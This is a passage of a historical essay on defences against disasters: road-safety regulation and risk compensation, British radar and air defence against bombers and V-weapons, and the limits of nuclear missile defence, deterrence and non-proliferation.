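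Deaths can also rise in one group while the overall average falls. US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, and cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026).

Britain did much better for pedestrians, at least by the number killed. They made up about half of all road deaths in the 1930s, and their deaths peaked during the blackout of the Second World War. About 3,000 were still dying each year in the mid-1960s, compared with about 400 in the early 2020s. Deaths fell partly because people stayed off the streets. Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg (1990) found in *One False Move* that 80 percent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, compared with 9 percent in 1990. Keeping children indoors prevents deaths, but it also takes away some of their freedom,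 which casualty figures don't measure.

### Which measures saved lives

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, and the first standards took effect in 1968. By then the death rate had fallen by 70 percent from its 1920s level. It had been falling by about 2.8 percent a year, and over the next 20 years it fell by about 3.6 percent a year. This is a much smaller change than the one after the 1852 steamboat law, partly because new standards affect the death rate only as people replace their cars.

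The most thorough accounting is a 2015 NHTSA study, which estimated that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The annual number rose from 115 to 27,621 over that period. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the total. The study includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so the 1966 law isn't responsible for all the lives saved.

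These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in the death rate came from safer vehicles and how much from other changes. About 21,700 occupants of cars and light trucks died in 2012, and about 49,300 would have died without the safety equipment, so the equipment cut the death rate by 56 percent. The actual rate for occupants fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012, according to Safety+Health magazine. If the 1960 rate is 100, other changes lowered it to about 43 and safer vehicles lowered it from there to 19, so each cut the rate by about the same proportion.

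It is harder to divide up the other half:

- **Drink-driving law.** Britain introduced roadside breath tests in 1967. Ross (1973), in *Law, Science, and Accidents*, found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights at first fell by about two-thirds, but that the effect faded as drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone. In the United States, NHTSA credits minimum drinking ages with saving more than 30,000 lives since 1975.
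- **Licensing.** Britain made new drivers take a test from 1935, and road deaths fell from about 7,300 in 1934 to about 6,500 in 1935. A 30 mph limit in towns arrived in the same year, so nobody can tell the two apart. The evidence is better for graduated licences, which restrict new drivers from, for example, driving at night. Shope (2007), in *Graduated Driver Licensing*, reviewed evaluations and put the reduction in crashes among the youngest drivers at 20 to 40 percent.
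- **Road design.** Retting, Persaud and colleagues (2001) studied 24 American junctions that engineers had converted to roundabouts, and estimated that crashes causing injury fell by 76 percent. But Noland (2003), in *Traffic Fatalities and Injuries*, compared US states from 1984 to 1997 and found that road improvements in general, such as wider lanes, had not reduced deaths.
- **Trauma care.** MacKenzie and colleagues (2006) compared severely injured patients at US trauma centres with similar patients at other hospitals. Those at trauma centres were 25 percent less likely to die within a year. The patients included victims of falls and shootings as well as crashes.

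Bernardi and colleagues use road deaths to illustrate their framework, in which drink-driving laws are avoidance, seat belts are defence and trauma care is remedy. Adding up the separate estimates of lives saved would count some lives twice, because a driver saved by a seat belt no longer needs to be saved by trauma care.

### Whether safer cars invite riskier driving

The estimate of 613,501 lives mostly compares what happens to people with and without the equipment once they are in a crash. It accounts little for any effect the equipment has on the number of crashes. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety equipment does affect that number. Drivers trade safety against things they want, such as a faster journey. If a seat belt makes a crash less deadly, drivers risk less by driving fast, so we should expect them to do it more.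 Pedestrians would then face faster cars without any protection of their own.

Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the new equipment. Peltzman used data from before the 1966 law to predict what deaths would have been without it, and found that actual deaths were no lower. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled almost all of the benefit. In his account, the equipment saved some occupants, but the riskier driving killed more pedestrians and caused more non-fatal accidents. Critics replied that the result depended heavily on how he set up the prediction.

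Later evidence suggests that riskier driving does not cancel out the whole benefit of safety measures, at least for seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used differences in when American states passed belt laws. They found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant sign that it made driving more careless. In Britain, the long fall in pedestrian deaths continued after front-seat belts became compulsory in 1983. However, the geographer John Adams pointed to a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths just after the law as a sign of riskier driving.

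Peltzman's argument fits some other equipment better. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among the drivers they studied, and suggested that these drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. A plausible explanation for antilock brakes is that drivers can feel them working and learn to rely on them, whereas they would not notice a stronger door latch. This explanation fits airbags less well, because most drivers never see one inflate.

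Drivers' behaviour clearly matters a great deal. The US death rate rose by about a quarter during the pandemic, from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, and cars and roads can hardly have become that much more dangerous in two years. But the evidence as a whole suggests that when cars become safer, drivers usually offset only part of the gain by taking more risks.

### Why these defences worked

Boiler explosions and car crashes were common enough to learn from. Hartford could see that sawmills had more explosions than power companies, partly because they maintained their boilers poorly, and could charge sawmills more. But frequent accidents alone didn't lead to laws. Lawmakers acted after the *Moselle* and Brockton explosions, which each killed many people at once.

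The lessons also remained valid. The Franklin Institute's 1836 findings were just as useful in 1852, so the 16-year delay led to deaths but did not make the eventual defence obsolete. When the hazard changed, as with rising steam pressures, engineers had chosen the change themselves and could test for it in advance. ASME's code grew from 114 pages in 1915 to more than 16,000 in 2001. The defence did weaken against drinking drivers who worked out the odds of a breath test, the nearest thing to an adapting opponent.

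Finally, someone with the power to prevent accidents had to pay when prevention failed, which for insured boilers was the insurer. Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured and exploded often. Fitch observed that the number of explosions fell noticeably after federal regulators took over their inspection. Since 1974, US car makers have had to repair safety defects at their own expense.

Insurance worked less well for the rarest and largest disasters. Fitch thought predicting them from past explosions was like trying to predict earthquakes, and could only recommend the best possible inspections.

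## Bombers, radar and rockets, 1932 to 1945

Between the wars, British officials found the effects of air raids as hard to predict as insurers found the worst boiler disasters. They knew that bombers could reach London, but they had only a few First World War raids from which to judge what a sustained attack might do.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a leading member of the government, warned the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" (*A Fear for the Future*, 1932). He argued that defending fighters would have to find the bombers somewhere in the hundreds of cubic miles of air over a large city, perhaps in cloud. He concluded that the only defence was to bomb the enemy's civilians faster than the enemy could bomb Britain's. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he thought the attack surface was too large for any realistic number of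 fighters to cover.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that an air attack might last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy describes how planners repeatedly used a rule of thumb of 50 casualties per ton of bombs. By that rule, causing those 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons, or 600 tons a day.

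German bombs, missiles and cross-Channel guns killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom and seriously injured 86,182 over more than five years of war, according to HyperWar's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. The committee had expected about ten times as many deaths in two months. The weight of bombs explains little of this difference. Titmuss, also on HyperWar, puts it at about 71,000 tonnes, roughly twice what the forecast implied, though spread over years. The planners' larger mistake was to overestimate the harm per ton. Each ton killed or seriously injured about two people, and counting lighter injuries would not bring the figure anywhere near the forecast 50. Shelters and evacuation explain some of the gap, but the forecast was also poor. The death toll is therefore a bad measure of how well the fighters and guns performed.

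### From a radio echo to an air defence system

The Air Ministry set up a small committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for better defences, and it first met in January 1935. The ministry had asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its pilot. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that this would take far too much power, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of an ordinary radio signal for a receiver to detect the reflection.

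Watson-Watt and Wilkins tested the idea on 26 February 1935. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry while they watched a receiver in a field some miles away. They detected the bomber from about eight miles away.

The test showed that an aircraft was present, but not where it was. To measure distance, the researchers sent out short radio pulses and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has travelled 186 miles, to an aircraft 93 miles away and back. The government kept the work secret. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether new methods had disproved his claim about bombers. Baldwin mentioned "valuable progress" but declined to give details, according to *Air Defence* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

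When war began in September 1939, Britain had about 20 radar stations, known as Chain Home, along its southern and eastern coasts. They could detect high-flying aircraft about 100 miles away, which is half an hour's flight at 200 miles per hour. A fighter squadron needed roughly a quarter of an hour to take off and climb to the bombers' height. The margin was smaller near the Strait of Dover, where German airfields were close.

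Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command from 1936 to November 1940, built a system to use this time:

1. Radar operators telephoned the position, height and estimated size of each formation to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters.
2. Staff there compared overlapping reports, removed duplicates, separated friendly aircraft from hostile ones and produced a single track for each raid.
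3. Chain Home faced out to sea, so once a raid had crossed the coast, the volunteers of the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear and telephoned their own reports.
4. Group headquarters, each responsible for a region, received the tracks and chose which squadrons to send.
5. Controllers at sector stations followed both the raid and their own fighters, and radioed directions to the pilots until they could see the enemy.

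The organisation mattered as much as the radar. Germany also had good radar in 1940, but had no comparable national system for directing fighters with it. In exercises at Biggin Hill in 1936, before the RAF's own radar was ready, controllers used simulated radar reports to work out how to steer fighters towards bombers. Without such direction, fighters would have had to patrol constantly in the hope of meeting a raid. *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948), an official despatch by Dowding's successor, Sholto Douglas, describes standing patrols as inherently wasteful. Accurate tracks solved much of Baldwin's problem, because pilots no longer had to search so many cubic miles of sky.

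Between July and October 1940, Germany lost roughly 1,700 to 1,900 aircraft in the Battle of Britain and Fighter Command lost roughly 900 to 1,050, depending on the count. More than 500 of Fighter Command's airmen died, and trained pilots became dangerously scarce. In his despatch, published in The London Gazette (1946), Dowding describes the situation as "critical in the extreme", with most squadrons fit to fight only unescorted bombers. Collier (1957) judges in the official military history, *The Defense of the United Kingdom*, that a German victory in this daylight battle might have made the country indefensible.

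Many bombers did get through, as Baldwin had predicted. But he had overlooked that an air force must send the same crews back repeatedly. If the defenders shoot down 5 percent of the bombers on each raid, only about 36 percent of crews survive 20 raids, compared with about 90 percent if the defenders shoot down half of one percent. A defence can therefore end a bombing campaign while stopping only a small share of each raid.

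### The night raids of 1940 and 1941

At night the defenders fell far short of 5 percent. The Luftwaffe began heavy night raids on London in September 1940, and civilian deaths rose from about 1,150 in August to 6,700 in September, according to Titmuss's figures on HyperWar. The defenders claimed 79 night bombers in September and October, which Douglas put at about 0.5 percent of German night sorties.

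On 14 November 1940, about 450 bombers attacked Coventry and killed an estimated 554 people. Fighter Command flew 125 sorties that night. Its crews saw seven German aircraft and two crews opened fire, but they shot none down, according to HyperWar's *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of Collier's history.

Coastal radar and the Observer Corps could place a raid accurately enough for a pilot to find it in daylight, but not in the dark. Some night fighters carried their own radar, but its range was at most about three and a half miles, and less at low altitude. Someone on the ground first had to guide the fighter to within that distance of a single bomber, at about the same height. This required a new kind of ground radar that showed the bomber and the fighter on one screen. The first few sets arrived around the end of 1940, and 11 stations were in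 place by the end of April 1941.

HyperWar's *Analysis of British Night-Fighter Effort* gives monthly figures for twin-engined fighters, the type that carried radar. The last column is calculated from them.

| Month in 1941 | Sorties | Radar detections | Combats following a radar detection | Such combats per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84 | 44 | 2 | 2 |
| February | 147 | 25 | 4 | 3 |
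| March | 270 | 95 | 21 | 8 |
| April | 342 | 117 | 50 | 15 |
| May | 643 | 204 | 74 | 12 |

The chance that a sortie led to a fight rose about fivefold in four months. But many fights did not destroy a bomber, and the official claims were too high. On 10 May, the night of the last big raid on London, the defences claimed to have destroyed 28 aircraft, about 5 percent of the German effort. German records show eight losses, or less than 2 percent, and one of those crashed on take-off. At that rate, more than 70 percent of crews would survive 20 raids.

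The heavy raids stopped soon afterwards, mainly because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Douglas believed his fighters would otherwise have forced the raids to end, but Collier considered the contest between the night bombers and the air defences a draw at best.

For most of this period, other measures did more to limit the harm than shooting down bombers did. The government had moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and their mothers, out of the cities in September 1939, although many soon returned. It had also given households more than two million small steel shelters for their gardens. Belfast's experience suggests how much such measures could achieve. After a first heavy raid in April 1941, many residents left the city and others learned to take shelter as soon as the sirens sounded. Casualties in the second raid were about a quarter of those in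 the first.

Fire often did more damage than explosives. On 29 December 1940 incendiary bombs started nearly 1,500 fires in London, and the fire brigades could not reach them all while they were small. The government then made the public responsible for watching their homes and workplaces and putting out incendiaries. Some teams interfered with the radio beams that German crews used for navigation, and others lit decoy fires in open country. In March 1941, 16 of 17 decoy fires attracted at least some bombs.

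### The flying bomb and the rocket

In 1944 Germany began using the V-1 flying bomb, a small pilotless jet aircraft, and the V-2 rocket. Each carried about a ton of explosive. Shooting down 5 percent of either would have achieved very little, because they had no crews and weren't meant to return. The defenders had to destroy most of them.

The V-1 offensive began on 13 June 1944. The bombs flew straight, which made their course easy to predict, but they travelled at about 350 miles per hour and at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. This was too high for light guns to be effective and so low that heavy-gun crews struggled to turn their guns fast enough. Guns and fighters also got in each other's way. In some weather, gunners had to stop firing whenever a fighter chased a bomb into their area, and both bombs and fighters moved so fast that mistakes were common. During the first five weeks, guns destroyed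 fewer than a tenth of the bombs the defences observed.

On 13 July an officer named Geoffrey Ambler proposed moving the whole belt of guns from the hills south of London to the coast. Watson-Watt had independently reached much the same conclusion. Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defences, ordered the move that afternoon. HyperWar's *The Flying Bomb*, another of Collier's chapters, reports that the heavy guns were ready on the south coast by dawn on 17 July. The full redeployment, including new defences around the Thames Estuary, involved 23,000 people and 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition. Fighters now patrolled over the sea and inland, leaving the coastal belt to the guns.

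The guns also received new equipment from the United States. The SCR-584 radar tracked a bomb precisely, and an improved predictor, a mechanical or electrical computer, calculated where to aim. Proximity fuses made shells burst near a target, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an exact time setting. A shell that missed and failed to destroy itself could be dangerous, which would probably have limited the use of these fuses inland, but gunners on the coast could fire out to sea.

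HyperWar's *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* provides the numbers behind these percentages:

| Period | Bombs observed | Destroyed by all defences | Destroyed by guns | Destroyed by fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 42% | 9% | 32% |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 59% | 32% | 22% |
| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 638 | 63% | 52% | 11% |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 73% | 70% | 3% |

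The defences improved sharply during the second period. They destroyed half the bombs in the first week after the move, 74 percent in the third week of August and 83 percent in the last days of the main offensive. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached and only four reached London.

Collier gives the redeployment more credit than any other change, but the new equipment arrived at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects cleanly. The number of bombs also mattered. In the week before the move, after Allied raids on storage depots had reduced the rate of fire, the old arrangement had a success rate of 57 percent.

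None of this helped against the V-2, which first hit London on 8 September 1944. It climbed more than 50 miles, reached about 3,500 miles per hour and landed roughly five minutes after launch. It fell faster than sound, so people heard it only after it had exploded. No fighter could catch it, and no gun crew could track it and aim in time.

Frederick Pile, who commanded the anti-aircraft guns, proposed filling part of a rocket's predicted path with shell fragments. HyperWar's *The Long-Range Rocket* records that Pile's staff thought 150 shells would have a one in 50 chance of destroying a rocket, while one scientific adviser put the chance at one in 100 and Watson-Watt at one in 1,000. A later panel thought 400 shells might raise it to one in 30, which would mean firing 12,000 shells for each rocket destroyed. The Chiefs of Staff refused a trial. Intercepting ballistic missiles remained a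 problem after 1945, when the warheads could be nuclear.

Attacking the launchers was not much easier. A V-2 crew needed only a small hard surface, such as a section of road, and could set up among the houses and woods of The Hague. Fighter-bombers sometimes interrupted the launches, but on 3 March 1945 a larger raid missed its target and hit a crowded Dutch neighbourhood. The rockets stopped on 27 March, when the crews withdrew, largely to avoid capture by advancing Allied troops.

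V-1s killed 6,184 civilians in Britain, or about 0.8 for each bomb the defences observed. V-2s killed 2,754, or about 2.5 for each of the 1,115 rockets that fell on Britain or just offshore. The warheads were similar, so much of this threefold difference probably arose because defenders could shoot down V-1s and warn people they were coming.

### What successful defence required

How much warning people needed depended on what they had to do. Half an hour allowed fighters to meet a daylight raid. A few minutes' notice of a V-2 was useless for interception, but it was enough to close the floodgates that protected the London Underground where it ran under the Thames. From January 1945 the authorities sent the Underground 228 warnings, of which only eight were false, and only three rockets fell in London without a warning. They did not extend the system to the public, partly because so many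 rockets landed outside the capital.

The defenders also needed to know roughly where an attack would come from. The V-1 ramps in northern France pointed mostly at London, so Hill could concentrate his guns along one stretch of coast. On 24 December 1944, German aircraft launched V-1s towards Manchester from off the east coast, beyond the end of the gun line. Thirty V-1s crossed the coast, the defences destroyed none, and 37 people died. Pile explained in a despatch in The London Gazette that he never had enough equipment or people to defend every town the enemy might attack.

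Most of the successful defences took years to prepare. More than five years passed between the Daventry test and the Battle of Britain. Work on radar for night fighters began in 1936 and continued with interruptions, but it did not produce steady results until March 1941, six months after the heavy raids on London began. Preparation time helped only where engineers knew of a defence that could work. British intelligence was investigating the V-2 in 1943, more than a year before the first one landed, but Britain did not find a way to stop it in that time.

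Finally, one commander, Hill, controlled all the fighters, guns and balloons. He was therefore able to move the guns within days, without consulting the Air Staff, who disapproved when they found out. Nobody had the same control over the bombing of V-weapon sites. Allied commanders disagreed about its importance, and in August their target list grew to more than 130 places. By September they had dropped about 98,000 tons of bombs on targets connected mainly with the V-1, more than 40 times the weight of explosive that V-1s had delivered to London. Collier concluded that the guns, fighters and balloons had won the battle, and that the bombing had achieved little for the effort involved.

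## Nuclear missiles and missile defence

The V-2 rocket, which Britain never learned to stop in flight, was a forerunner of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from North Korea to Boston in about 40 minutes. After seven decades of work, no country can reliably defend its cities against such missiles. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and far fewer countries have them than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Governments relied mainly on the threat of retaliation and on control of the materials needed to make a bomb, and interceptors did little to prevent nuclear attacks or the spread of nuclear weapons.

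### Why interception is hard

A single nuclear warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a technical review of US defences. An interception rate that would be excellent against ordinary missiles is therefore not good enough against nuclear ones. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the rest. Those that landed did little damage, largely because Iran had aimed at air bases, which are hard to damage. If even one of the missiles that landed had carried a nuclear warhead to a city, the same interception rate would not have prevented a catastrophe.

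The defender can attack an ICBM in three phases of its flight. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume. The warheads are still attached, so one hit can stop them all. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or on an aircraft usually has to start within about 500 kilometres of where it will meet the missile, and the defender has to fire it less than a minute after sensors detect the launch.

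The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This midcourse phase gives the defender more time, but there is no air to slow light objects down. A metal-coated balloon therefore follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many such decoys, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. It can also explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to disrupt the defender's radars.

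In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. The whole phase lasts about a minute, so interceptors must be close to the target and can protect only a small area, such as one city or military base.

Attackers can also put several warheads on one missile, as the United States began to do in 1970. A defender could stop them all with one hit in the boost phase, but needs several hits once they separate.

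### How many warheads get through

Suppose an enemy launches 100 warheads and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target. With one interceptor per warhead, ten warheads get through on average. If the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead and their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. On average, one warhead still gets through, and the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

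| Interceptors per warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through if half the failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 90% | 5.0 |

The last column drops the assumption that interceptors fail independently. It assumes that some problem defeats every interceptor for five warheads in every hundred. The sensors might, for example, mistake a decoy for the warhead and send all the interceptors after it. Extra interceptors then barely help. Lohn's layers of computer security also depend on independent failures. The American Physical Society considers shared failures a serious problem for missile defence, because a design flaw or a good decoy would affect every shot.

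### Nitze's test

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed two conditions for deploying a new missile defence. The defence had to be able to survive an attack, since otherwise it would be a tempting first target. Expanding it also had to cost less than adding the missiles needed to offset the expansion (a cost-exchange ratio below 1), so that the other side could not overcome it simply by building more missiles. The Reagan administration adopted both conditions as policy.

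The interceptors that now protect the United States cost about $70 million each, and the plan is to fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. If an extra missile with one warhead costs the attacker $100 million, stopping it with four interceptors costs the defender $280 million, or 2.8 times as much. If the missile also releases five convincing decoys that cost almost nothing, the defender has to engage six objects with 24 interceptors. That costs $1.68 billion, about 17 times what the attacker spent.

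A much richer defender could perhaps afford that against North Korea, but it would lose an arms race against Russia or China, which can afford many more missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model supports the same conclusion.

### From Sentinel to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1967 the United States announced Sentinel, a thin nationwide defence against the small missile force that officials expected China to build. Sentinel's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and many people near the proposed sites around cities such as Boston and Chicago objected. President Nixon replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, which would use much the same equipment mainly to protect American missile silos. Silos were easier to defend than cities because the country could lose half of them and still be able to retaliate, while a defence that lost half the cities would have failed.

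The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to limit their defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. The American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, after the United States had spent about $6 billion on the programme. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it. Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could easily have overwhelmed 100 interceptors.

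Reagan revived the idea of protecting the whole population in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". One of its designs, Brilliant Pebbles, would have placed many small interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces this idea to BAMBI, an Air Force programme that began in 1961. The United States spent about $30 billion on the initiative over ten years and never deployed Brilliant Pebbles.

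The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* blames inconsistent priorities and funding under both parties for the limited defences the United States has today. Steadier funding would probably have produced more interceptors, but it would not by itself have made them cheaper than the missiles and decoys they had to stop.

### The ground-based system

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, citing the threat from countries such as North Korea. It hurried to meet the president's 2004 deadline for a new system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which now has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into a warhead and destroys it by force of impact. The Pentagon installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an interception test.

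The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the American Physical Society's review. The tests were easier than a real attack. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM, and in every successful test the testers had chosen a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The testers had never tried the system against several missiles at once and, as of 2021, had not used complex countermeasures.

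If the rate of 11 in 20 held in wartime, four independent shots would stop a given warhead 96 percent of the time. Even then, if North Korea launched ten missiles, each with one warhead and no decoys, the defender would use 40 of its 44 interceptors and face a one in three chance that at least one warhead got through. The review concludes that the system's capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years.

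The Pentagon plans to add a new interceptor that carries several kill vehicles, which would let it engage more objects. Each interceptor will cost more than half a billion dollars, including development.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has an official price of $185 billion. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

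Orbiting interceptors account for most of the difference. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO's design needs 7,800 of them, costing $743 billion, to engage just ten ICBMs launched at about the same time. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to intercept a missile launched from it. Atmospheric drag also brings each one down after about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy roughly 30,000 over two decades.

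That is $74 billion per missile engaged, or about 740 times the attacker's cost if an extra missile again costs $100 million. This ratio uses the defender's average cost, while Nitze's test uses the cost of stopping one more missile. The two should be fairly close here, because satellites account for most of the cost and an eleventh simultaneous missile would require hundreds more of them.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a cheaper system of up to 2,000 satellites, each weighing 40 to 80 kilograms, for a total of $25 billion. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, argues that satellites this light could not intercept missiles. The kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kilograms before fuel, and the satellite would also need a rocket powerful enough to reach a missile within minutes.

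Attackers could also make interception harder. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missile appears to burn out in under three minutes, and Defense Department studies found that designers could cut this to less than one minute. An attacker could launch many missiles from one area, where only a few interceptors would be in range. It could also shoot down the nearest satellites first with inexpensive short-range missiles, so the design might well fail Nitze's survivability condition too.

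Officials have since narrowed the programme's first goal. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and that newer technology will follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress he will not build these interceptors if they prove unaffordable, according to DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026).

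The two cost estimates therefore probably describe different systems. CBO had to invent its own design because the Pentagon had kept its plans secret. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that CBO received its first briefing only in late September, five days before a Senate hearing at which Senator Angus King asked "who is protected and who isn't?" In November, Senate appropriators called for an independent cost estimate. By then the programme had committed all of the nearly $25 billion Congress had given it (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026), but its funding for 2027 was uncertain.

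Even the narrower goal is demanding. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, note that one missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. At four interceptors per warhead, stopping ten would take almost the whole existing stock. A dozen Russian or Chinese missiles, fired to coerce the United States, could carry 60. (Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society's review, so the two are not independent assessments.)

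### Whether defences make war more likely

A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop most of a weakened retaliation. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one side can also intercept up to 90. If that side waits to be attacked, 910 warheads get through. If it strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the rival can retaliate with only 100, and ten get through. The defence makes a large difference only if its owner strikes first. The rival therefore has reason to build more missiles, or to launch them at the first warning of an attack, before they can be destroyed. Missile defence can thus create Jervis's security dilemma, just as an army can.

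Some historical evidence supports this argument. The American Physical Society lists fear of missile defences as one important reason why the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed more than 10,000 powerful nuclear warheads. More recently, Russia's President Putin has presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone, as answers to American defences. Such statements are hard to weigh, because a government can also cite a rival's defences to justify weapons it wanted anyway.

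Supporters of limited defence reply that a few dozen interceptors pose no threat to Russia's arsenal but might save a city from a North Korean attack or an accidental launch. Even an unreliable defence could make the leader of a small nuclear state doubt that one or two missiles would get through. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, also warns that leaving the United States vulnerable could let China and Russia coerce it with nuclear threats.

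This reply is convincing only if the defence stays limited, and Russia and China have little assurance of that. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Congress dropped the word "limited" from its description of the missile threat in 2016, and Trump's order named attacks by equal powers. Lamb and Grego also include "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks a limited defence might have to stop, and that use is the most worrying one for Russia and China.

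### Deterrence and locks

Without a reliable defence, the nuclear powers depended on deterrence. Each kept enough weapons where an enemy could not easily destroy them, especially on submarines, to retaliate after any attack. Deterrence counts as avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' framework.

Deterrence may be why the Cold War never became a nuclear war, but luck also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the signal a false alarm. Deterrence also offers little protection against a terrorist group with no territory to threaten, or against a soldier who acts without orders.

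Locks on nuclear weapons reduce the danger from theft and unauthorised use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Arming a locked weapon requires a code that the troops guarding it do not have, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks do not prevent a launch that a country's leader has ordered.

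### Keeping the number of nuclear states low

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, compare it with each country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They aim to notice if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium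 or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The treaty has had serious failures. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, which led the agency to seek wider powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty is also not the only reason other countries don't have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

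All these efforts were feasible because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is nearly identical chemically and only about 1 percent heavier, so separating the two takes an industrial plant. The alternative, plutonium, requires a reactor and a facility to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 percent of US GDP. More than four-fifths of the money went to the sites that made the uranium and plutonium.

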